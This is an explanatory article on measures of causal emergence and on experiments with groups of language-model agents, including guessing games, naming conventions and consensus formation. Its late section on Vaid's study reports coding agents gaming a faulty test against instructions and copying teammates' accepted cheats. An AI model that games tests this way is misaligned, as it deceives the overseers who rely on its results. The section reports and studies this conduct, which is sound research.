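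If an experimenter sets the system to each of its four states a quarter of the time, each state is also the next state a quarter of the time, so the entropy of the next state is 2 bits. After "both on", the next state is certain. After each of the other three states, three outcomes are equally likely, which leaves log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of uncertainty. The average uncertainty is ¾ × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so the effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

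Merging the three changeable states into one, "not both on", leaves two states, each of which always leads to itself. The effective information is therefore 1 bit, 0.19 bits more than before the merge.

This gain comes from removing noise, because it no longer matters which of the three states comes next. Merging can also remove overlap between causes. Suppose each robot lights its lamp only if both lamps were on in the previous step. Nothing is random now, but three different states lead to "both off". As before, the effective information is 0.81 bits, and merging those three states raises it to 1 bit.

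| Description | Entropy of next state | Uncertainty left once the chosen state is known | Effective information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four states, random changes | 2 bits | 1.19 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Four states, overlapping causes | 0.81 bits | 0 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Two merged states, in either case | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, separates these two influences. "Determinism" is 1 if every state has a single possible successor and 0 if the next state is completely random. "Degeneracy" is 1 if all states lead to the same successor and 0 if all successors are equally common. For a system with *n* states:

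effective information = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ *n*

The random lamps have a determinism of 0.41 and a degeneracy of 0, so the score is 0.41 × 2 = 0.81 bits. Merging halves log₂ *n* from 2 to 1 but raises determinism to 1, so the score still rises. In a larger example with no noise, Hoel describes six logic gates that each switch on only if both their inputs are on. Merging states removes overlap and raises the score from 2.43 bits to 3.

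### Is the choice of interventions arbitrary?

Critics including Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee (2022) and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2017) have objected to setting every state equally often. This matters for the lamps because the experimenter chooses "both on" a quarter of the time in the four-state description but half the time in the two-state description.

This change accounts for the whole gain. If the experimenter chose "both on" half the time and each of the other three states a sixth of the time, the four-state description would score 1 bit too. If they kept the original proportions of a quarter and three quarters after merging, the two-state description would score only 0.81 bits. In general, merging states cannot increase mutual information for any fixed set of interventions, because it discards detail.

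The gain can become very large for the same reason. Hoel considers a system in which one state never changes and the rest change at random among themselves. With eight states, the detailed description scores just over half a bit. As the number of states grows, this score falls towards zero because the experimenter chooses the stable state less often. The two-state description still scores 1 bit.

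Hoel defends equal interventions by comparing them to a randomised trial, in which researchers assign treatments themselves so that the result reflects what the treatments do. *Flickering Emergences* gives a similar reason, which is that equal probabilities stop the score from depending on which states happen to be common. Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, add that someone testing a light switch compares "up" with "down" without weighting each position by the number of atomic arrangements that correspond to it.

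These are good reasons to use equal interventions within one description. They don't show that a higher score after merging reflects extra causal power in the system, because someone with the detailed description could choose the same interventions. Hoel's own comparison with communication supports this objection. A good code can send more information over a noisy channel by using its inputs well, without changing the channel. Similarly, the merged description identifies the most informative way to intervene on the lamps.

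In a different defence, *Consilience in Causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2025) examined over a dozen measures of causation from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields, and found examples of causal emergence with all of them, under several choices of intervention. The effect is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one formula. Effective information was the most conservative measure. But they also show that the measures combine the same two ingredients, how reliably a cause produces its effect and how necessary it is for that effect, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a dozen independent results would be.

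### Ambiguous interventions

Eberhardt and Lee also objected that interventions on merged states can be ambiguous, and that the order of the simplifying steps can change the result. A different rule for the lamps illustrates both problems. If both lamps are off, both come on at the next step. Any other state stays the same.

If we again merge the three states other than "both on", an instruction to set the lamps to "not both on" is ambiguous. Switching both off always leads to "both on", but leaving one lit never does. Averaging over the three states gives "both on" a probability of one third, which describes neither case. The merged description also predicts that both lamps will be on after two steps with probability 5/9, but following the original states for two steps and then merging gives one third.

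Researchers can avoid this by rejecting such groupings. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, starts the system in every possible state, compares the detailed and coarse descriptions over the next five steps, and discards any grouping for which the two differ. Jansma and Hoel later dropped this check. They report that it made no significant difference to their results, but do not show the data.

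### Is the result causal, or emergent?

Comolatti and Hoel mention another objection, that effective information captures only "explanatory" causation, not real causation. *Emergence as the conversion of information* describes a reductionist view in which a coarse description is useful only because people have limited computing power. On this view, the coarse description compresses the detailed one, and compression can never add information.

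Hoel (2026) replies in *Quantifying emergent complexity* that prediction is not causation. Anyone who knew the state of every particle in a room could predict that its thermostat would read 20°C. The room's temperature was necessary for that reading, but the exact arrangement of particles was not, since many other arrangements would have produced it. This is a good argument for citing the temperature as the cause. But the particles may still have been sufficient to produce the reading, so the argument leaves open whether the temperature has causal power of its own.

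In Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017), Hoel called the theory a way of claiming that "your agent description is really real". But causal emergence is neither strong emergence in Chalmers's sense nor weak emergence in Bedau's. The merged lamps' behaviour follows from the detailed rules, which rules out strong emergence, and it can be derived without a simulation, which rules out weak emergence.

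Causal emergence also depends on uncertainty in the detailed description, and disappears if that description has neither noise nor overlap. A gain could therefore reflect only what a modeller left out. Hoel answers that even if all uncertainty came from incomplete knowledge, it would vanish only in a model of the entire universe, and nobody could intervene on such a model from outside. Reynolds's boids simulation is a counterexample, because it is complete and deterministic, yet a programmer can still interrupt it and move a boid. Any causal emergence in that flock would have to come from overlap.

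### The revised theory

In a revision that appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in a journal in January 2026, Hoel identifies two faults in the original theory. It relied on effective information, which requires giving every intervention equal weight and misses some cases of causal emergence. It also picked out only the highest-scoring description, although a system can work at several levels, as a computer does with circuits, machine code and applications.

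The new score uses the same ingredients but leaves out the number of states:

score = determinism − degeneracy

Hoel writes this as determinism plus "specificity" minus 1, where specificity is 1 minus degeneracy. The score equals effective information divided by its maximum, log₂ *n*. For the random lamps, the score rises from 0.41 to 1.

This changes the result for some systems. Hoel gives an example with eight states in two groups of four, where each state leads to any of the four in its own group with equal probability. The effective information is 1 bit both before and after each group is merged into a single state, so there is no causal emergence under the original theory. The new score, however, rises from 0.33 to 1 with the merging. This gain shrank as Hoel made each state more likely to lead to itself, and vanished once every state always did.

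Hoel still recommends equal interventions but no longer requires them. In the lamp example, keeping the original proportions of a quarter and three quarters after merging gives a score of 0.81, twice the detailed description's 0.41. This answers the complaint that the gain depends entirely on changing the interventions. But both descriptions carry the same 0.81 bits, and the score rises only because merging lowers the maximum from 2 bits to 1. The new score therefore measures how efficiently a description uses its states rather than how much causal information it contains.

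Under the revised theory, a system can therefore count as emergent even when its parts do not interact. Suppose one robot's lamp never changes and nine others go on and off at random. The detailed description carries 1 bit out of a possible 10, so it scores 0.1. A description that records only the constant lamp scores 1. The gain is 0.9, although the robots do not interact and the coarse description merely omits the other nine lamps.

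To deal with the second fault, Hoel merges states a few at a time and records how much causal power each step adds. The entropy of these gains, called "emergent complexity", is zero if a single step provides the whole gain and higher if the gain is spread over several. Hoel compared two similar eight-state systems. In one, most of the gain came at the last step, and the emergent complexity was 1.67 bits. The other had useful intermediate groupings, and its emergent complexity was 2.56 bits.

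Hoel examined only one sequence of mergers in each system. Jansma and Hoel considered every grouping and credited each one only with what it added to the best of the finer groupings beneath it. In a system of six states, the detailed description scored 0.63. Grouping the states into suitable pairs raised the score to 0.84, but another grouping with the same number of states scored 0.13, so a coarser description does not always score higher. In a system of five states, only five of the 52 possible groupings added anything.

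The number of ways to group a system's states grows quickly, reaching 4,140 for eight states. Jansma and Hoel used a shortcut for larger systems but tested at most 40 states, far fewer than the 1,024 states of ten robots that each have one lamp, either on or off.

### Learning the coarse description from data

According to *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems*, the original framework also applies only to systems with discrete states and time steps. This excludes boids with continuous positions. For such systems, researchers have trained neural networks to find a coarse description. Yuan and colleagues describe two of these methods, the Neural Information Squeezer (NIS) and its successor, NIS+, which directly maximises effective information.

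*Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* introduced NIS+. It works as follows:

1. An encoder compresses the detailed state into a smaller set of numbers.
2. A second network predicts the next values of these numbers.
3. A decoder turns the prediction back into a detailed state, which has to be close enough to what really happened.
4. Another network works backwards from the later numbers to the earlier ones. Training it to do this well raises the effective information.
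5. The program weights the data to imitate setting all values of the coarse description equally often.

The accuracy requirement in step 3 prevents a trivial solution in which the encoder gives every state the same description. The researchers also present this requirement as an answer to Eberhardt and Lee's objections about ambiguity and order. It keeps the coarse description close to the data, but it doesn't specify how to physically set one of the learned numbers.

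The researchers first tested NIS+ on a simulated epidemic in which the shares of healthy and infected people followed known equations. The networks received only four noisy measurements of these two shares. NIS+ recovered the underlying dynamics more accurately than NIS, especially where there were few examples.

They then simulated 16 boids on a canvas 300 units wide, in two groups of eight that had a constant tendency to turn in opposite directions. The detailed description used four numbers for each boid, or 64 in total. They used the networks to produce coarser descriptions with 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The supplement reports causal emergence for every size tested, with the highest score at eight numbers. Four of these mainly reflected the positions of one group and four those of the other. The predicted flight paths stayed close to the simulated ones for 50 steps, especially at the start.

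NIS+ divides effective information by the number of dimensions. As in Hoel's revision, a coarse description can therefore score higher even if it carries less information in total.

The researchers also added two kinds of noise. Errors in measuring the boids increased causal emergence, as long as predictions stayed accurate enough, because the coarse description could average the errors out. Random turns by the boids reduced causal emergence because they broke up the flocks.

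The experiment shows that the networks can find a sensible summary of a flock without being told which boids belong together. It is weaker evidence that the flock's interactions produced the causal emergence, because the researchers imposed the two groups and their turns. Boids that started together with the same turning tendencies might have followed similar paths without responding to one another. A run with those responses switched off would have provided a null model, but the researchers do not report one.

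### Where the two approaches disagree

The researchers also calculated Ψ for the same flock, using the eight learned numbers as the macro variable. Ψ was far below zero at every level of measurement noise, and they concluded that their own measure was better at identifying causal emergence. But a negative Ψ is inconclusive, as *Reconciling emergences* warns, so the two measures did not contradict each other. The researchers suggest that Ψ was so low partly because it mishandles information that the boids share, the problem that Sas and colleagues' corrections address.

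Disagreements between the measures are clearer in small systems of lamps. The table gives the largest gain from merging states and a part–whole score calculated with all starting states equally likely.

| System | Gain in effective information | Gain in the revised score | Part–whole score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lamps: "both on" stays, other states change at random | 0.19 bits | 0.59 | Ψ = 0.19 bits |
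| Three lamps: parity stays the same with probability 0.9, otherwise random | None | 0.35 | Ψ = 0.53 bits |
| Two lamps: one never changes, the other is random | None | 0.50 | No synergy |
| Two lamps: one never changes, the other comes on if exactly one was on | None | None | Δ = 1 bit |

In the last system, each state leads with certainty to its own distinct next state. The detailed description has no noise or overlap, so no coarser description can improve on it. There is therefore no causal emergence under either version of Hoel's theory. But there is downward causation under the part–whole approach, because the second lamp follows an exclusive-or rule.

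The third system gives the opposite result. Leaving out the random lamp makes the description more efficient, so the system shows causal emergence under the revised score. It shows none under the part–whole approach, because the constant lamp alone carries all the information about the future and considering both lamps together adds none.

The results differ because Hoel's theory doesn't consider how a system divides into agents. If we relabelled the four states of the last system without saying which lamps were on, its scores under Hoel's theory would stay the same, but we could no longer calculate Δ. For a flock or a team of robots, part–whole measures therefore come closer to capturing what the agents do jointly, while Hoel's theory is better suited to choosing how much detail a model of the group needs.

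## Do groups of language-model agents show emergence?

Part–whole measures require a record of what each agent did, which is easy to obtain for groups of language-model agents. A large language model is a program, trained on vast amounts of text, that writes a reply to the text it receives. Researchers turn it into an agent by repeatedly describing a situation to it and treating its reply as an action.

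Researchers can look for emergence in groups of language-model agents in two main ways. They can apply information measures to the agents' choices, or compare how agents behave alone with how they behave together. This comparison is easier with language-model agents than with birds because the experimenter controls everything an agent reads.

### A guessing game without communication

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, took the first approach, using a game that Goldstone and co-authors had developed for people. Ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They never see one another's guesses and don't know how many agents there are.

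The game is hard because agents that all use the same strategy usually fail. Suppose the target is 137. If all ten agents guess 13, the total is 130, and if they all guess 14, it is 140. The group can swing between these two totals for ever. It would succeed if, for example, seven agents guessed 14 and three guessed 13.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1:

- **Plain:** the prompt explains the game and recommends guessing the midpoint of the remaining range.
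- **Persona:** each agent also receives a character, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music.
- **Theory of mind:** each agent has a persona and is also told to consider what the others might guess and to complement them. Psychologists use "theory of mind" for reasoning about what others think.

### Three tests and two shuffles

Riedl measured how far each guess was from an equal share of the target, then reduced this to "high" or "low". The macro variable was the group's error, the total minus the target, reduced in the same way. There were three tests:

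1. **Emergence capacity** is the synergy in two agents' present guesses about their next pair of guesses. The group's score is the median over all pairs.
2. **The practical criterion** is Ψ, the information the group's error carries about its own next value, minus what each agent's guess carries about it.
3. **The coalition test** measures how much three agents' guesses together reveal about the next error, and how much more this is than the best pair reveals.

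In a short record, chance patterns can look like real dependence. Riedl therefore compared each score with scores from shuffled versions of the same data, which served as null models. The row shuffle swaps guesses between agents within a round, which keeps the total but breaks up any lasting roles. The column shuffle rearranges the data over time.

Riedl describes the column shuffle in two ways. In the main text, the shuffle preserves each agent's own dynamics and disrupts the alignment between agents. In the appendix, it moves all the agents' guesses together, in blocks of two rounds. The second version does nearly the opposite, because it keeps the agents aligned within each round and breaks up their individual patterns over time. A group could score higher than data shuffled this way merely because its members are individually predictable.

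### Synergy under every prompt, stability under one

The table gives the main results. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null model were correct. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant.

| Result | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant emergence capacity | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| p-value for Ψ being above its shuffled level | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
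| p-value for three agents predicting the next error better than in shuffled data | 0.97 | 0.85 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Riedl concludes that groups had synergy under all three prompts. After Riedl removed trends over time, the evidence for emergence capacity under the theory-of-mind prompt was only marginal (p = 0.099).

Three agents' guesses predicted the group's next error only under the theory-of-mind prompt, which Riedl interprets as a sign of stable coordination. But adding a third agent's guesses to those of the best pair barely improved the prediction, so this stability came from alignment between pairs of agents. The best-coordinated groups were the least likely to show significant emergence capacity.

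Success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both in the first ten rounds did better (p = 0.014). Riedl's explanation is that a group needs both shared goals, which produce redundancy, and complementary roles, which produce synergy.

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, succeeded in 5.5% to 14% of games, depending on the prompt. Three larger models succeeded in 51% to 75%. One of them, Qwen3, kept reconsidering what the other agents might be doing, so Riedl told it to repeat its last guess if it had reconsidered more than once.

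### Why did so few groups pass?

On the practical criterion, about 3.5% of the 600 GPT-4.1 groups (about 21) had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 30 expected by chance. Yet the pooled p-value for all the groups was below 10⁻¹⁶.

Riedl pooled the results with Fisher's method, which sums −ln *p* over all the groups, so moderately low p-values contribute as well as very low ones. If all 600 groups had a p-value of 0.2, no single group's result would be significant, but the pooled result would be extremely significant.

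The 21 groups that passed the test cannot explain the pooled result. The pooled p-value depends on the sum of −ln(p) over all 600 groups. With no real effect, that sum would be about 600, but a pooled p-value of 10⁻¹⁶ requires about 824. Riedl used 200 shuffles, so the smallest p-value above zero is about 0.005. Even if all 21 groups had that value, they would contribute only 111. The other 579 would contribute about 488 by chance, for a total of 599. The excess must therefore come mainly from groups that failed the test, whose typical p-value would have to be about 0.28 rather than the 0.43 expected by chance.

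A weak effect in every group could lower the p-values this much, but it should also have pushed more groups below 0.05. If the effect shifted every group's score by the same amount and the scores followed a bell curve, about 60 groups would have fallen below that threshold.

Short games explain part of the shortfall. A group that finishes in six rounds has three blocks of two rounds, which can be ordered in only six ways, so its p-value can hardly fall below one in six. But only about 23% of groups finished before round ten.

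The null model may also be a poor match for the game. If shuffling removes something that nearly every group has, such as a regular swing between "too high" and "too low", most groups will score slightly above most of their shuffles whether or not the agents coordinate. More simply, the calculation may have recorded some p-values as exactly zero, which can happen when a score is higher than those of all 200 shuffles, and a single zero would make the pooled result infinitely significant.

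The pooled test depends little on how many groups pass. With Llama 3.1 8B, almost the same share of groups passed, 3.3%, but the pooled p-value was 1.

In a second analysis, which avoids pooling p-values, Riedl subtracted the median shuffled score from each group's Ψ. The typical difference was above zero, at about 0.07 bits after time trends were removed. This is better evidence of a small average effect, but it doesn't mean that Ψ itself was positive. With errors recorded only as high or low, Ψ cannot exceed 1 bit, yet the largest difference was 4.9 bits, so the median shuffled score in that group must have been far below zero. A positive difference therefore doesn't establish causal emergence, as a positive Ψ would.

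### Synergy without roles

Even real synergy can arise among agents that do not complement one another, because every agent in this game hears an announcement that depends on all the guesses. Suppose three agents each guess high or low, and all are then told "too high" if most guessed high or "too low" if most guessed low. After "too high", each agent independently guesses low with probability 0.6, and after "too low" it guesses high with the same probability. The majority's present state carries 0.064 bits of information about its next state, and each agent's present guess carries 0.017 bits about that same next state. Subtracting the three agents' values from the majority's gives a Ψ of about 0.013 bits. The score is positive although the agents have no roles and do not consider one another.

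Emergence capacity can be positive even without shared feedback. Suppose two agents alternate between high and low, each from a random start. Their present guesses together carry 2 bits about their next pair of guesses, and each guess alone carries 1 bit. Both of the redundancy formulas that Riedl used count 1 bit as shared, which leaves 1 bit of "synergy" between agents that never affect each other. Two non-interacting boids got a positive score for the same reason.

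Riedl describes one of these formulas, minimum mutual information, as conservative because it tends to overestimate redundancy. For two agents, however, overestimating redundancy has the opposite effect and inflates synergy, because synergy equals the joint information minus what each agent carries alone, plus the redundancy.

Riedl did try stricter baselines, but the results conflicted. In one check of emergence capacity, Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two. After removing each agent's straight-line trend, the plain and persona groups had significant synergy and the theory-of-mind groups did not (p = 0.99). After removing the behaviour of simulated agents that all used the midpoint strategy, only the theory-of-mind groups had significant synergy (p = 0.025). Riedl considers the second baseline stricter and attributes the first result to sparse data. That may be right,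 but the ranking of the three prompts still depends on the choice of baseline. A more direct null model would give each agent the feedback from a different group's game, which would break the link between the agents without changing their strategies.

### Must emergence involve synergy?

In October 2026, Riedl and Fernando Rosas, the lead author of *Reconciling emergences*, proposed a general rule. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue as follows:

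1. AI researchers use "emergence" and "synergy" for several different things, including circuits inside a model, teams that outperform single agents, and people who do better with an AI's help.
2. Without a shared criterion, nobody can compare these claims or properly dispute them.
3. Information decomposition separates what the parts provide individually or in duplicate from what they provide only jointly.
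4. A system's behaviour is therefore emergent only if it carries synergistic information about "task-relevant outcomes".

They contrast this with "emergent abilities", a common AI term for skills that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. Some of these sudden gains may result from how researchers score the tests.

The argument depends mostly on the step from the third point to the fourth, which assumes that only joint information can make a whole more than its parts. This assumption follows from the definition of causal emergence in *Reconciling emergences*, but not from other definitions. If every bird in a flock carries the same information about where the flock is going, there is no synergy. The flock can still meet De Wolf and Holvoet's definition, because it has a coherent pattern that no bird represents.

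The criterion may also include too much. "Only if" makes synergy necessary for emergence but not sufficient, yet Riedl and Rosas treat any synergy as enough in an example about people answering questions with an AI's help. People improved even on questions that the AI could not answer alone. One objection is that the AI may only have drawn out what they already knew. Riedl and Rosas reply that this is synergy by definition, because the knowledge appeared only when the two worked together. By that reasoning, a reminder that helped someone answer a question would also count as emergence.

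Riedl and Rosas call the criterion precise and falsifiable, but acknowledge that the theory doesn't determine which parts, target, timescale or redundancy formula to use. Two researchers could therefore apply the criterion correctly and reach opposite conclusions about the same agents, much as Riedl's two baselines gave opposite results. Researchers must also decide what counts as "task-relevant", since a flock or a traffic jam has no task.

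They want to clarify what simpler measures capture, not replace them. This weaker proposal is more convincing. Anyone who says that a team is more than the sum of its agents should specify the agents and the outcome, and rule out that the agents all supply the same information.

### Naming conventions

The second approach needs no decomposition. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeatedly paired 24 agents at random in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). Each agent in a pair picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see its last five interactions, but its prompt did not mention that it belonged to a larger group.

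Groups of all four models settled on a single letter, three of them within about 15 rounds. Much simpler simulated agents, which only remember and repeat words, also reach consensus in this game. More surprisingly, some letters won far more often than others, even with models that had no detectable preference at the start.

The baseline for that comparison was an agent's first choice, made with an empty memory. With only the letters Q and M available, Llama 3.1 70B chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with no preference. Yet its groups favoured M. The bias came from the way agents responded to their histories:

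| An agent's history | Next choice |
|---|---|
| Played M and met Q, then played Q and met M | M, 85% of the time |
| Played Q and met M, then played M and met Q | Q, 45% of the time |

The two histories are mirror images, so an unbiased agent would respond to them in mirror-image ways. By the third interaction, the average probability of choosing M had risen to 56%. Agents then encountered M more often, which reinforced their tendency to choose it.

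Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that the collective bias is hard to deduce from isolated agents. This is true if the only test is an agent's first choice, but the asymmetry exists in a single agent, and testing that agent with the right history would reveal it.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words for every possible memory, then simulated groups using only these probabilities. The results closely matched those from groups of real language-model agents. Interaction could strengthen or reverse a model's initial preference, or create one where there was none. When the choice was between "her" and "his", for example, groups settled on "her" with two of the models and on "his" with two others, although the individual agents began with nearly identical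 preferences.

They also found that chance mattered less in larger groups. Above a certain size, which ranged from two agents to about 10,000, every group that reached consensus chose the same word. Equations for the share of agents in each memory state could then predict that word without simulating individual agents. This comes close to what Bedau calls a short-cut derivation, so the outcome is less likely to count as weak emergence in a very large group than in a small one.

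Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how stable the conventions were by adding agents that always used the rival letter. The share of these agents needed to make the group switch letters ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was already established.

### Consensus among up to 1,000 agents

In August 2026, *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reported on a study of much larger groups. The study first appeared as a preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024). The published version is titled *AI agents can coordinate via majority following beyond human scale*, according to AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*.

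Half the agents start with one of two meaningless options, such as "k" and "z", and half with the other. At each step, one randomly chosen agent sees a list of everyone else's options and states which it wants to support. The agents have no memory, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority. The researchers randomly swap the two names to cancel out any preference for a particular letter.

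For nine of the ten models, a single formula described the probability of choosing the first option:

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

Here *m* is the first option's lead as a share of the group, and β is the "majority force". Suppose 30 of 50 agents support "k", so *m* is 0.2. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random. If β is 1, it picks "k" with probability 0.6, the same as the option's current share. If β is 3, the probability is 0.77, so the majority tends to grow. Lasting agreement therefore requires β to be above 1. Complete consensus in a large group requires a higher β, roughly half the natural logarithm of the number of agents, which is about 3.5 for 1,000 agents.

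In 20 simulations with groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo always reached full consensus, and Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. The majority force usually weakened as groups grew, which limited group size to about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size tested. The average time to consensus for 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents comes from a single run, so the evidence is thinner for the largest groups.

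The researchers compare these limits with the 150 to 300 people in an informal group. Öz notes that people coordinate through relationships, language and shared goals, while these agents only read a list. De Marzo told Öz that the study shows "a basic ingredient", not an ability to work together on complex tasks.

The consensus is a property of the group, but it follows from a response that researchers can measure in one agent at a time. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, tested how well individual responses predict group behaviour by replacing language-model agents with simple rules fitted to a few hundred to a few thousand of their answers. The rules reproduced group-level results from eight published simulations, including this one. They worked best when every agent responded to the same group-wide quantity. When agents responded only to their neighbours, a rule for the average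 agent remained inaccurate however large the group was.

A later study, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), added real preferences by testing nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, such as support for renewable energy or fossil fuels. When conformity is strong and the preference is weak, a group can keep favouring the option it would normally reject if a large enough majority supports that option at the start. This was possible for more than 60% of the pairs with Google's Gemma 3 27B. In one test, the researchers added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50, then removed them. The group kept the new opinion, although none of its members remembered the added agents.

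### The spread of cheating

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, examined whether agents learn to cheat from one another. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid ran 17 experiments, fixing the design and main analysis of each in advance. They included 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in.

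Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing special code to get round a test, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code, usually marked "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if not.

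Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. The agents had not yet interacted, although Vaid describes this cheating as having emerged spontaneously. A further experiment traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. Single agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents that did not read it cheated in 4 of 68.

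The evidence for spread is much stronger, because Vaid controlled what appeared in the record:

| Model or setting | Baseline | Cheated | Comparison | Cheated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | No accepted cheat in the record | 44% | One accepted cheat | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | No accepted cheat in the record | 9% | One accepted cheat | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | No accepted cheat in the record | 17% | One accepted cheat | 58% |
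| New problem, same conversation | Record had been empty | 32% | Had seen an accepted cheat | 70% |
| Networks of 256 agents | No neighbour cheated | 2% | At least one neighbour cheated | 44% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat "accepted" as permission. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, which supports this. Most agents still copied the cheat, so the record also seems to influence them by showing them a method. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one still cheated.

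The word "contagion" also overstates how social the effect is. All 84 agents copied the accepted cheat when the record presented it as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 copied it when the record presented it as the agent's own earlier attempt. Most of the effect therefore requires only a record of a cheat that worked, even if no teammate was involved.

The networks are the best test of group behaviour. Vaid placed one cheater and 64 agents that submitted honest code in each network. Every agent could see six neighbours' latest code, without labels. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but reached only 12% when the honest agents posted warnings. In separate teams of 256 with an empty record, only 2 of 159 agents cheated, so size alone does not explain the rise. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated even though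 each network had a planted cheater, so whether cheating spreads evidently depends on the task.

### Would imitation count as emergence?

Imitation can involve synergy, depending on how agents combine what they see, even though an agent that copies another adds no new information. The table gives exact values for an agent whose next action is determined by what its neighbours did. In the first three rows, each neighbour cheats independently half the time.

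| The agent's rule | Information from all neighbours together | Sum of information from each alone | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy one particular neighbour | 1 bit | 1 bit | None |
| Cheat if either of two neighbours cheated | 0.81 bits | 0.62 bits | At least 0.19 bits |
| Follow the majority of three neighbours | 1 bit | 0.57 bits | At least 0.43 bits |
| Follow three neighbours that always act alike | 1 bit | 3 bits | None |

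Following a majority is synergistic because one neighbour's action doesn't reveal what the others did. Groups that reach consensus by following the majority can therefore have synergy while opinions are still divided. Once everyone agrees, each agent's opinion reveals all the others, and the synergy disappears. By this criterion, a group of 1,000 agents would show emergence only before it reaches consensus.

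Riedl and Rosas write that cloned or perfectly synchronised parts can supply only redundant information. For this to be true, "cloned" has to refer to what the agents do, not the model they run, because the third row shows that agents with the same model and rule can have synergy if they are in different states.

Vaid did not measure synergy. A single accepted cheat raised cheating by GPT-5.6 Luna to 96%, and three raised it to 100%, so its agents nearly followed the rule in the second row. Under that rule, imitation could produce some synergy, and so count as emergence, in a network where several neighbours might cheat, but not in a pair, where an agent sees only one teammate.

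Other criteria separate consensus from cheating more clearly. Consensus is a relation between agents, whereas a single agent can cheat, and the share of agents that cheat is an average, which Ryan's definition excludes. The spatial pattern of cheating in a network could also qualify as emergent, because it depends on which agents are neighbours.

### How current are the models?

Most of these experiments used models that were well out of date by December 2026, when the strongest public models included GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Riedl's main model, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025, and the newest models in the first naming study and the study of 1,000 agents date from mid-2024. Vaid used much more recent models. Most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, one generation behind GPT-6.2, and the other models included Claude Opus 5.5.

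The older results do not extend straightforwardly to newer models. De Marzo and colleagues found that more capable models generally followed the majority more strongly and reached consensus in larger groups, which suggests that current models might conform even more. But Claude Opus 5.5, one of the most capable models in Vaid's study, never copied a cheat. Which company developed the model does not explain the difference either, because in a 2026 study by Hu and co-authors, cited by Vaid, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

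## How can emergent behaviour be managed?

Managing emergent behaviour means producing useful group behaviour, or preventing harmful group behaviour, without directing every action of every agent. This is hard because a rule that works well for each agent can work badly for the group. Engineers have repeatedly met this problem in computer networks.

### How one computer can take over a shared cable

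Early Ethernet networks connected many computers to one cable. If two computers transmitted at once, their signals collided and both had to try again. Lecture slides from the University of Washington describe the standard rule for retrying, binary exponential backoff. After the first collision, a computer waits 0 or 1 time slots, chosen at random. After a second collision on the same packet of data, the range grows to 0 to 3 slots, after a third to 0 to 7, and so on up to a maximum of 1,023. The computer gives up after 16 attempts. Once a packet gets through, the count of attempts resets to zero.

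The rule makes sense because repeated collisions usually mean that many computers are competing. Hayes and Molle, in *Solving Capture in Switched Two-Node Ethernets by Changing Only One Node*, note that the average time to resolve collisions grows only logarithmically with the number of computers.

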